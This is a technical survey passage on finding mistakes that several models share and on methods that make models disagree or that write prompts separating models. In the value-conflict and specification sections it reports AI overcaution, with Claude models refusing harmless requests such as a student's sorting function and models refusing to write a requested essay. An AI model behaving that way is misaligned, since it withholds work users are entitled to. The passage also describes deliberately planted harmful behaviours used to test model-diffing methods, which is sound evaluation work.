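$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models' answers match, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would match if the models had the same accuracies but erred independently. A $\kappa$ of 0 means the answers match no more often than chance. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of ten-option questions and give the same answer on 91%. Independent models would both be right on 81% and would choose the same wrong option on about 0.1%, so $\kappa = (0.910 - 0.811)/(1 - 0.811) \approx 0.52$. Across 130 language models, $\kappa$ rose with accuracy,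 even though Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

More recent models share mistakes too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in 400 pairs. They were right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. With $n$ models and an average correlation of $\rho$, the paper estimates how many independent models they are worth as

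$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4.$$

Wrong reference labels could inflate this correlation. If a benchmark marks the worse response as the better one, every accurate model appears to err on that pair. Suppose each model appears to be wrong on 8% of pairs, and half of those pairs are mislabelled. The correlation would be about 0.48 even if the models' real errors were independent. The paper shows that random label errors barely change the correlation among ten weaker models, but this is because those models make so many mistakes of their own.

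Evidence from forecasting has a similar weakness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for all three models, so two forecasters who answered 50% every time would have a correlation of 1.

Comparison misses a mistake only if every model gives the same wrong answer, which is rare with many models. In the Colombian law study, the best of the 15 models got 9.5% of the questions wrong, but all 15 failed on only 1.6%, so comparing them all would have exposed more than four-fifths of the best model's mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found only 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong, and on most of these the models did not all choose the same answer.

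Adding a weaker model can also help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of a frontier model and a small open-weight model had a correlation of 0.07. But the small models were right on only 66% of the pairs, so most of their disagreements with a frontier model would be the small models' mistakes.

Adding models helps much less when they all learn from the same confounded data, in which two or more features always occur together. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, trained 100 image classifiers in the ordinary way on each of three confounded datasets, and on each dataset all 100 relied on the same shortcut. Average accuracy on unfamiliar data may also fail to reveal such a shortcut. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures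 from Spurious Correlations*, studied benchmarks on which models with higher ordinary accuracy also do better on unfamiliar data overall, and found coherent groups of examples within them for which this was not true.

A language model used as a judge may share the mistake too. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B grade free-text answers without a reference solution. It marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model scored 41%.

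### D-BAT: training a second model to disagree with the first

Pagliardini and colleagues train the models one after the other, in a method they call D-BAT (diversity-by-disagreement training). They train the first model as usual. The second must fit the same labelled data while disagreeing with the first on a set $U$ of extra, unlabelled inputs. For two classes, 0 and 1, it minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)} L\big(h_2(x), y\big) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{\tilde{x} \in U} \log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big).$$

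Here $L$ is the usual training loss, $h_2$ is the second model, $p_1(0)$ is the first model's probability for class 0 on the extra input $\tilde{x}$, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the disagreement penalty. The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that the models would give different answers if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. If both models give class 0 a probability of 0.9, the sum is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model gives it 0.1 instead, the sum is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20.

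The example of red circles and blue squares shows why this works. Suppose the first model learned colour, and the extra inputs are red squares and blue circles. The first model calls a red square a circle, so the second lowers its penalty by calling it a square. Likewise, the second model calls a blue circle a circle. These answers and the training labels all match the shape rule. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for any two yes-or-no features that always match in the training data and never match in the extra data.

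The table gives accuracy on test images where the misleading feature no longer predicts the label, or on test images from a new source. For each dataset, Pagliardini and colleagues trained two models and kept the one that did better on labelled validation images. In the first three rows, the misleading feature also appeared at random in the validation images.

| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, extra inputs from the test source | D-BAT, extra inputs from elsewhere |
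|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Coat or dress, with a matching digit above it | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Car or truck, with a matching digit above it | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumour detection in a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| 65 kinds of household object in a new style | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% |

For coloured digits, the last column covers only the digits 0 to 4, on which ordinary training reached 27.1%. The extra inputs in that column were the digits 5 to 9 in random colours. The gains are large where one feature fully confounds the label, and almost zero for household objects. For cars and trucks, most of the gain disappeared when the extra inputs came from elsewhere and showed frogs, cats and other classes.

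### DivDis: training several models to be independent

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train several models at once. Their method, DivDis, uses one network with a shared body and several output layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. In their example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so one head could learn the animal and another the background. With $f_i$ as head $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ as its answer on an extra input, the heads minimise

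$$\sum_i L(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(\hat{y}_i; \hat{y}_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term is the loss on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the extra inputs, which is zero when knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. The third keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix $p(y)$, so that no head can answer "cow" to every extra photograph.

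Lee and colleagues aim for independent answers rather than maximum disagreement, because a head can disagree completely with another by using the same feature and reversing its answer. Pagliardini and colleagues object that independence can be the wrong goal. If the inputs are only red squares and blue circles, the shape rule and the colour rule always give opposite answers. Their mutual information is then at its maximum, so DivDis penalises the pair of models the tester wants.

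Which method is right depends on the extra inputs:

| Extra inputs | How often the shape and colour rules agree | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red squares and blue circles only | 0% | Rewards the shape rule | Penalises the shape rule |
| All four combinations equally | 50% | Also rewards wrong answers on red circles and blue squares | Rewards the shape rule |
| Red circles and blue squares only | 100% | No help | No help |

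*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this pattern with simple linear classifiers and with images that pair a digit with a car or truck. D-BAT did best when the shortcut was wrong on every extra input, and DivDis did best when it was right on half of them. In other conditions, each method's accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower. When the shortcut was right on every extra input, both methods fell to chance. Random colours suit D-BAT well, because with ten colours the colour rule is right on only about one digit in ten.

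### Picking the right model with a few labels

Someone still has to determine which model learned the right feature. Lee and colleagues rank the extra inputs by how far apart the heads' predictions are, label the few at the top, and keep the head that gets the most right. They usually use 16 labels, but one was enough on the digit-and-vehicle images.

Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on photographs of water birds and land birds, where every training photograph shows a bird on its usual background. On the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background, the chosen head reached 82.4% accuracy. Two ordinarily trained models had both learned to classify by background, so the better of the two, picked using the same labels, reached 36.0%. DivDis with 4 labels also beat two methods that used 128 labels for further training.

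A few labels are enough to choose between two models because, when they disagree on a two-class input, exactly one of them is right. If the better model is right on 90% of the disagreements, a single label identifies it 90% of the time, and a majority of five labels identifies it 99% of the time. If the labels match each model about half the time, probably neither has learned the right feature, and the tester should train more models. If each label were equally likely to match either model, a given model would match 13 or more of 16 labels only about 1% of the time.

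For a tester, the labelled inputs are the result. If the judge agrees with the extra model and disagrees with all the original ones, the original models share a mistake. The input is a realistic example of that mistake if the extra inputs were realistic. A person can also supply the labels after looking at which parts of the input each model uses. On the digit-and-vehicle images, a map of the pixels that influenced each head showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle.

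### Sampling the extra inputs from a generator

D-BAT and DivDis both need extra inputs in which the confounded features no longer occur together, and a tester may not have any. DiffDiv, a method from Scimeca and colleagues, produces them with a diffusion model trained on the same confounded data. This model generated some new combinations of features, such as hearts in colours that no heart had in the training data.

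They suggest that this happens because diffusion models can represent features such as colour and shape separately. If so, a generator may learn which colours and shapes exist before it learns that they always go together. The experiments do not test this explanation directly, but it fits what happens during training. To follow the process on simple coloured shapes, Scimeca and colleagues trained a near-perfect classifier on the complete dataset and used it to count the new combinations at each point. They describe three stages:

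1. Early in training, many samples show new combinations, but the images do not yet look like the data.
2. In the middle stage, which they call originative, there are fewer new combinations, but the images look right.
3. Late in training, the samples closely match the training data and new combinations become rare.

The useful stage ran from about 10 to 100 passes through the data for the coloured shapes, from 450 to 800 for one set of faces, and from 1,000 to 1,200 for another. No generator was trained for more than 1,200 passes, so the useful stage for the second set of faces may last longer.

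Most real datasets have no classifier that can count new combinations. Scimeca and colleagues found that the models trained on the samples could be used instead to choose a generator. The best generator greatly increased the variety of the models' answers while reducing their accuracy only a little.

### How many models dropped the shortcut

Scimeca and colleagues test which feature each model uses with a benchmark called the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test for Machine Learners (WCST-ML). In its training set, several features each predict the label perfectly. For the coloured shapes, these features are colour, orientation, size and shape. The benchmark has one test set per feature, in which only that feature still predicts the label. A model counts as using the feature whose test set it classifies most accurately.

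They trained groups of 100 small image classifiers on three such datasets, with five different rewards for disagreement. For each dataset, they drew the extra inputs either from 3,000 generated images or from real images left out of the training set, in which the features vary independently. The table averages the results over the five rewards.

| Data and shortcut | Dropped the shortcut, real extra images | Dropped the shortcut, generated images | Ordinary accuracy, no reward | Ordinary accuracy, real extra images | Ordinary accuracy, generated images |
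|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes (colour) | 10% | 8% | 100% | 81% | 82% |
| UTKFace faces (ethnicity) | 27% | 11% | 92% | 84% | 81% |
| CelebA faces (pale skin) | 5% | 4% | 86% | 76% | 72% |

Scimeca and colleagues conclude that generated images work about as well as real ones. This holds for the coloured shapes and for CelebA, but on UTKFace the real images moved about two and a half times as many models off the shortcut. The most successful reward on UTKFace pushes each model away from the group's average answer. It moved 38 of the 100 models off the shortcut with real images and 23 with generated ones.

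A model that stops using the shortcut does not necessarily learn the feature a tester wants. On the coloured shapes with generated images, at most 2 of the 100 models switched to shape under any of the rewards, and most of the others that stopped using colour switched to size. Training models to disagree mainly moves them to the next easiest feature. This can be enough for a tester who needs one good model out of 100 and has labels to find it, but if the label depends on the hardest feature, a smaller group may contain no such model.

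The counting rule is also lenient, because a model that guesses on every test set still scores highest on one of them, and the benchmark assigns it that feature. Across the five rewards, the ensemble's accuracy on the features that models had switched to rose by 2.9% to 8.2% on the coloured shapes and by only 0.5% to 2.0% on CelebA. Some of the models that dropped the shortcut had probably learned little in its place.

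### The price in accuracy

The ordinary validation images have the same confounding as the training data, so a model that truly learned shape or size should do as well on them as one that learned colour. In the ordinary accuracy columns, the models that the reward pushed to disagree were 8 to 19 percentage points less accurate on average, which suggests that many of them learned a new feature poorly.

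An earlier version of the work, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023), shows a more extreme case of the same trade-off. With generated faces and one of the rewards, 46% of the models stopped relying on ethnicity, but ordinary accuracy fell from 93% to 59% on a two-class task, where guessing gives 50%. With the reward that kept accuracy at 89% to 90%, only 1% of the models stopped relying on ethnicity.

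Dropping the worst models recovers some of the lost accuracy. Scimeca and colleagues kept every model that no longer relied on the shortcut and added only some of the others. This raised accuracy from 86% to 95% on the coloured shapes with one reward, but only from 65% to 72% on CelebA with another.

The extra model is used only for testing, so its lower accuracy matters mainly because it causes disagreements that reveal no mistake in the original model. If the original model is right on 100% of ordinary images and the extra model on 82%, they disagree on 18% of them, and the extra model is wrong each time. The tester should therefore look for disagreements among inputs with new combinations of features and use ordinary inputs only to estimate how often the extra model alone is wrong.

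### When forced disagreement finds nothing useful

If the generator never recombines the features, the extra inputs look like the training data, and training the extra model to disagree on them conflicts with fitting the labels. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that too strong a reward for disagreement on such inputs can make the second model give wrong answers where the first was right. They had to vary the disagreement weight $\alpha$ from 1 down to 0.000001 between experiments, with smaller values for larger networks and for extra inputs closer to the training data.

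If the second model can easily tell the extra inputs from the training inputs, it can use the shortcut on the training data and reverse its answers on everything else, which satisfies the objective without learning a new feature. Generated images carry this risk because they may contain artefacts that real photographs lack, so a tester should check whether the second model still behaves differently on a few real inputs.

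Benoit and colleagues prove that diversity alone does not guarantee that any of the models beats chance. If two unlabelled inputs both have the correct label 1, three models could answer (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each pair of models agrees on at most one input, so the models are diverse by the usual standard, yet none is right on more than half. For any number $n$ of unlabelled two-class inputs, $2n - 1$ models can all differ in this way without any of them beating chance.

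The methods work in practice because neural networks favour some features over others, and the second-best feature is often a sensible one. The result therefore also depends on the type of network. Benoit and colleagues built a two-class image task and changed only the extra inputs. With one set, a simple fully connected network trained by D-BAT reached 89% accuracy and a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, reached 57%. With the other set, the fully connected network reached 55% and the ResNet-18 reached 77%. On two established datasets, using the second-best combination of architecture and pre-training instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Training five models instead of two did not close the gap.

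The follow-up paper *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the dependence on the mix of extra inputs. Its method encourages the models to disagree confidently on only some of the unlabelled inputs, so they can still agree on ordinary cases. This suits a tester whose pool consists mostly of inputs with the usual combination of features and only a few that separate them.

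All these methods need the training data, or at least labelled data with the same confounding, and enough compute to train more models. DivDis uses about twice as much compute per training step as ordinary training, and D-BAT needs a complete training run for each extra model. This is practical for image classifiers of the size in these experiments but much less practical for a large language model. A tester who suspects that several language models share a mistake would therefore usually start by adding models of different origin and ability to the comparison.

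## Having language models write prompts that separate language models

Training an extra model to disagree is rarely practical for large language models. Generating new inputs is much easier, because another language model can write as many prompts as the tester wants, on almost any subject, and nearly all will be fluent. The hard parts are getting prompts that resemble those of real users and deciding whether a difference between two answers matters.

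### Why text needs different methods

Gradient search can change an image by making tiny adjustments to its pixels, but a search over text has to replace whole words. Readers can notice each replacement, and a single one can reverse the meaning of a prompt.

A second difficulty is that two good replies to a customer's complaint may have hardly a sentence in common, even when the same model wrote both. One practitioner in *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people compare models' outputs, complained that an output from model A could just as well have come from model B. Another had asked her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times so that she could see the rarer responses. A tester who compares long answers needs the same-model baseline described earlier and a score that ignores differences in wording.

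An early study, *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman et al., 2022), compared the probabilities that models give to whole sentences instead of comparing long answers. People can compare sentences in the same way by choosing which of two they would be more likely to come across. The study covered nine models, from simple tables of word frequencies to GPT-2, and 100 people judged the sentences.

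All nine models predicted people's choices about equally well on random pairs of eight-word sentences from Reddit. When Golan and colleagues searched the Reddit comments for pairs that two models ranked in opposite orders, some models predicted the choices clearly better than others. For example, GPT-2 gave "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" a higher probability than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". Another model, ELECTRA, ranked the sentence about rust higher, as did all ten people who saw the pair.

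Golan and colleagues also built pairs by replacing words one at a time to lower a sentence's probability under one model but not under the other. Starting from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning", the search produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", to which ELECTRA assigned at least as high a probability as the original and GPT-2 a much lower one. These pairs separated the models even better, and the three weakest models predicted people's choices worse than chance. But people consistently preferred the original sentences to the altered ones, even where GPT-2 did not. This exposed a flaw in the models, which was the purpose of the study. It is a problem for a tester who needs realistic inputs, because the search drifts towards sentences that nobody would write. Golan and colleagues suggest that a strong enough language model could confine the search to one kind of text,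 such as medical questions. Later methods have a language model write the whole input.

### Prompts that force a choice between two values

Zhang and colleagues built their prompts around conflicts between values, because a model reveals its priorities when it has to sacrifice one good thing for another. They started with 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", that an earlier study had identified in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They drew 150,000 random pairs and, for each pair, had a language model write a user question whose answer would have to trade one value against the other.

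Many of these questions were too mild to make the models disagree. For example, no user would mind much if a chatbot declined to name its favourite piece of music. The writing model therefore rewrote each question twice, so that the user strongly favoured one value in the first version and the other value in the second. In one of these prompts, a user has to address the company's board in 30 minutes and wants a punchy paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. The model must either mislead the board or ignore the instruction by adding caveats.

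Zhang and colleagues used Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 to write the prompts, because the models differed in style and in the subjects they tended to choose. All three reasoned at length before writing, which made the prompts harder and kept them closer to the chosen values. Three prompts for each of 150,000 pairs of values would have made 450,000, and over 410,000 remained after the researchers removed refusals and incomplete attempts.

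Twelve models (five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI) then answered every prompt, producing about five million answers. Asking a model directly for a number had given unreliable scores, so Claude 4 Opus read all three versions of a question and wrote a seven-grade scale for each value, with a sample strategy at each grade. The grading model then placed all twelve answers on the scales in one pass. The printed grading prompt labels each answer with the name of the model that wrote it, so any bias the grader has about those models could affect the grades. A tester who copies the method should remove the names and shuffle the answers.

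The last step removed near-duplicates. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between prompts with an embedding model and multiplied it by the disagreement score. They kept adding the prompt furthest from those already chosen by this measure, and stopped when that weighted distance fell below 0.8. A prompt with a disagreement score of 2 therefore had to lie at least 0.4 from every chosen prompt, and one with a score of 1.5 at least 0.53. Of two similar prompts, the one with the higher disagreement score was more likely to be kept.

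The table shows how many prompts remained that reached the threshold, a disagreement score of 1.5.

| Models compared | Prompts remaining |
|---|---|
| All twelve | 43,960 |
| Five OpenAI models | 26,295 |
| Five Claude models | 20,790 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 21,953 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 10,160 |
| Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet | 9,245 |

Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 300,000 of their prompts were different enough from one another to draw different behaviour from a model. Over 220,000 of these made at least one pair of models disagree significantly, and over 70,000 produced substantial divergence across most of the models. The standard for "different enough" is generous, since two prompts that just meet it both come from a parent of young children deciding whether to accept an offer to help run a startup for 70 to 80 hours a week.

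Nearly one prompt in four divided most of the models, a high yield. But the study gives no matching figure for ordinary prompts, so it does not show how much of the yield comes from setting values against each other. It also does not report how much one model's answers to the same prompt vary, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

A standard deviation can miss a single odd model, so Zhang and colleagues also counted a model as an outlier if its grade differed by at least 4 points from those of at least 9 of the other 11. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were outliers most often, for opposite reasons. Grok 4 tended to comply where the others held back, for instance by telling an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris. Claude models tended to refuse harmless requests. Three of them would not simply write a sorting function for a student whose programming assignment was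 due the next day. Because any student could make that request, it is probably more useful to a developer than most of the elaborate dilemmas.

### What disagreement can reveal about a specification

Some developers publish a model specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave and guides their training. Zhang and colleagues wanted to find weak points in OpenAI's specification. They reasoned that a clear specification should lead five OpenAI models to behave alike. If the five respond very differently and every response breaks a rule, the rules may contradict each other.

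To test this, they had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read the full specification and judge whether each answer complied. An answer failed if at least two of the three judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for 1,000 prompts from each group.

| Prompts | All five OpenAI models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
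| High disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

All five models failed on about 11 of the 1,000 random prompts and on 51 of the 1,000 prompts on which they disagreed most, 4.6 times as many. Among those high-disagreement prompts, the share on which all five failed rose from 0.7% at the lowest disagreement scores to 9.7% at the highest.

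This is good evidence that disagreement helps find prompts that specification writers should read, but weaker evidence that the specification is at fault. Models make more mistakes on difficult prompts, so difficulty could cause both the disagreement and the failures even when the specification is clear. Five models from one company may also fail together because their training did not instil a clearly written rule.

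A further problem is that the judges often disagreed too. On 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1%, o3 with 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5%. Two judges gave the same verdict 72% of the time on average, but judges who flagged answers at random at those rates would agree about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several judges, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42.$$

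Agreement of 0.42 is moderate, since 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance. The measured failure rate depends heavily on how the verdicts are combined. At the highest disagreement scores, all five models fail on 9.7% of prompts by majority vote, and on 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to count as a failure.

Zhang and colleagues read the cases where judges disagreed and found that most arose because the judges interpreted the rules differently. In one case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the refusal because the specification lets a model push back politely for the user's own good. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because the specification lets users transform their own material. In this case, the judges' disagreement is more direct evidence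 of an unclear passage than disagreement between the tested models.

Disagreement also misses violations that all the models share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so the disagreement score was low. Zhang and colleagues count the refusals as a violation because, under the specification, models should provide perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. The specification includes a similar example about a tobacco company.

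Models can also disagree when none of them violates the specification. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, every model refused to explain homemade firearms, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed all the answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the specification is too coarse to distinguish good answers from adequate ones. Its writers might reply that they meant to leave that choice open.

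In one example from Anthropic's post on the study, about charging different prices in different places, Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for fairness and GPT-4.1 for profitability. According to the post, such questions have no objectively correct answer. Two models can therefore disagree on many of these prompts without either being wrong, so a tester can use the prompts to describe the models but not to count errors.

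### Comparing two models on ordinary prompts

Researchers can also use real user prompts instead of prompts designed to separate models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. The method then grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group in a sentence of the form "Model A does X more than model B". Finally, a judge checked each sentence on 500 other prompts.

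For each statement, Kempf and colleagues report its frequency (the share of the 500 prompts where the described behaviour occurs) and its accuracy (how often the statement identifies the right model in those cases). They argue for reporting the two separately, because a combined score can be the same for a rare but reliable difference and a common one that barely beats guessing.

They tried this on a Qwen model with extra training on risky financial advice, comparing it with the original. The summary correctly stated that the trained model gave harmful advice, with 100% accuracy and a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 prompts. It also stated that the trained model's answers were much shorter, and a direct count confirmed this, with an average of 68 tokens for the trained model and 496 for the original.

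The method also worked on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, where nobody had planted a difference. It found that the preview version used more tables. Tables appeared in 13.9% of that version's answers, compared with 0.7% of the other's. A rival method, which compares features that a neural network extracts from the answers, found the same difference but described it as more pipe and hyphen characters.

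In a third test, it missed the difference that Kempf and colleagues were looking for. A Gemma model had learned to assume that every user is a woman, but few WildChat prompts give a model any reason to mention the user's sex, and none of the 1,000 answers did. Prompts about clothes, pregnancy or forms of address might have revealed the assumption, but only a tester who already suspected something like it would have had a reason to use them.

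A tester can therefore use prompts like those of Zhang and colleagues to find differences between two models and see how large they can be, and prompts like those from WildChat to estimate how often users would notice a difference.

A summary needs to be tested on prompts other than the ones it was based on. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) keeps all the answers to one prompt on the same side of the split between answers used to write the summary and answers used to test it. Otherwise, nearly identical answers would land on both sides, and a statement could seem to hold for new cases when it only fits the old ones.

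Two related methods identify kinds of text on which models differ, and a tester could ask a writing model for more prompts of those kinds. *PromptSplit* finds the kinds of prompt within an existing set on which two models differ systematically, without sampling each prompt repeatedly. *BehaviorBox* compares the probabilities that two models give to existing text. Using it, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) found that larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and dialect.

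### Writing questions for a particular pair

In *Ask-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026), a language model tries to write a mathematics question that exactly one of two named models answers correctly. It first asks both models four trial questions and sees a summary of each response, then writes a final question for both to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves the final question three times to provide the reference answer, and the attempt counts only if all three solutions agree.

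Pratt and colleagues ran this on all 190 pairs from a set of 20 models, ten times per pair. Five writers took part:

| Writer | Questions that exactly one model solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 25.2% |

The weaker writers mostly failed by asking questions that both models could solve. The best writer succeeded most often with one small and one large model and least often with two strong ones. Its questions for small models were more often too hard, and those for large models too easy. Pairs of strong models with nearly equal accuracy, which a tester most wants to separate, are therefore the hardest to write for.

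If exactly one model answers a question correctly, that does not prove the question separates the models, because each answers it only once. Two copies of the same model would give this result half the time on a question that the model solves half the time. If one model solves the question 90% of the time and the other 10%, they would give it 82% of the time. A tester should therefore sample each model several times before keeping a question.

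Pratt and colleagues also trained a small model to write such questions. It earned a reward of 1 if exactly one of the two models answered correctly, 0.2 if both did and −0.2 if neither did. Training improved its success rate in all three runs. They suspect that the penalty helps because unclear questions tend to go unsolved. Unclear questions can also mislead a tester, because two models may interpret the same question differently and appear to disagree about the mathematics.

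The wording of a question alone can determine whether models disagree. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked four models to choose the most iconic symbol of Africa from a list of six animals, and each chose the lion 20 times out of 20. When asked only to choose one African animal from the same list, GPT-5.6 Luna always picked the giraffe and Kimi K2.6 always picked the lion, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly picked the elephant and Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly picked the zebra. In another case, all four chose the same playing piece for a board game, but each chose a different one when that option was removed.

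Yan and colleagues use these effects to construct questions. Several language models propose questions and possible answers, and the method keeps the questions that get the most varied answers. Another language model then removes options step by step and reverses any change that does not help. Ten of the resulting questions were enough to tell 25 models apart with 99% accuracy.

The result shows that recent models still differ in stable ways, but none of these choices is a mistake. A search that rewards only disagreement may well produce questions of taste, since they are easy to write and split models cleanly. A tester looking for faults should require questions whose answers a competent person could check.

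An agent can also choose what to investigate. The Alignment Forum post *building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that starts from a brief instruction, writes prompts for two models, forms a hypothesis about how they differ, and tests it with more prompts. In some runs the two models are identical, so any difference the agent reports is a false alarm. These runs serve as a baseline for the agent's findings, like the same-model baseline for a score.

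### Improving prompts over several rounds

A search can also feed its results back to the writing model, so that each round of prompts builds on the last. Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, do this in CompCon, a tool that compares image generators. It looks for prompts to which one generator adds something that the other leaves out:

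1. Both generators draw three pictures for each of 50 prompts. A model that takes images and text compares them and lists features that are more common in the first generator's pictures, such as flames.
2. For each feature, the tool sorts a larger set of prompts into those where only the first generator draws it and those where this does not happen.
3. A language model reads samples from both groups and describes what the prompts in the first have in common, such as strong emotions.
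4. It writes 25 new prompts that fit the description but do not mention the feature. The generators draw them, and the tool adds them to the two groups.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, and the tool returns the description that gave the largest share of successful prompts.

The ban in step 4 matters because either generator would draw flames on request. To decide whether a feature is present, the tool uses CLIP to measure its similarity to each picture. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the similarities for the two generators, a prompt succeeds when

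$$s_1 > t \quad \text{and} \quad s_1 - s_2 > \delta.$$

With the benchmark settings $t = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, similarities of 0.27 and 0.18 count as a difference, but 0.27 and 0.24 do not.

Dunlap and colleagues found that the image generator PixArt adds flames to scenes of strong emotion and wet streets to sad ones, while SDXL-Lightning does not. They also found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 was significantly more likely to show African American people when the prompt named a job in the media. A developer would be unlikely to guess the wet streets in advance, and the prompts that trigger them are ordinary requests.

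To measure how well the search works, Dunlap and colleagues planted 60 known differences by adding a feature to half of the prompts for a single generator. A language model then scored how well each description matched the truth, from 0 to 1. CompCon's best description averaged 0.59 after one round and 0.64 after five, and the extra rounds helped with narrow descriptions such as small dining rooms. Comparing word frequencies in the two groups of prompts scored 0.40, and a language model that only read captions of the pictures scored 0.03. The search costs about $0.50 to find the features and $0.02 for each further round on one of them. Planted differences are probably cleaner than those between real generators, and for the real comparisons the researchers had to set the two thresholds by looking at the pictures.

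CompCon doesn't check whether its prompts are realistic. *HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal et al., 2026) does, although it tries to make one model fail rather than make two disagree. First, one agent lists eight to eleven ways to make questions in a given field harder, and another searches the web, outside the benchmark, and writes a rubric for realistic inputs. *HARDEN* then takes an existing test question from that field with a known answer and changes only the question.

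The search runs for four rounds. In each, a language model writes eleven variants of the current question, and every variant has to pass three checks:

- It still contains the evidence for the original answer.
- It could plausibly turn up in real work, according to the rubric.
- The benchmark's software can still run it.

A majority vote of three language model calls decides each of the first two checks. The model under test then answers each surviving variant ten times. The next round starts from the variant with the fewest correct answers, excluding any that the model never gets right, since those may be impossible. One starting question can use up to 264 checking calls and 440 answers.

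On questions about company finances, medical research and contracts, HARDEN lowered accuracy for 52.4% of the starting questions. Having a language model rewrite each question once, under the same checks, did so for 12.7%. The repeated search clearly produces harder questions, but it is less clear that they stay realistic. Kumaran and colleagues asked people to judge real questions, questions written by GPT-5.6 and questions written by the much older GPT-3.5:

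| Financial questions accepted as realistic | By the automatic check | By people |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 90% | 60% |
| Written by GPT-5.6 | 95% | 70% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0% | 60% |

The check and the people agreed on only 51.7% of these cases. They agreed on 85.0% of medical questions, but the check accepted 90% of GPT-3.5's medical questions. People's judgements are not a firm standard either, since they rejected 40% of the real financial questions. They also judged that 39 of 40 altered questions still had the original answer, including 19 of the 20 that the automatic check had rejected. The check matched Kumaran and colleagues' own labels on 85.7% of a further 21 financial pairs.

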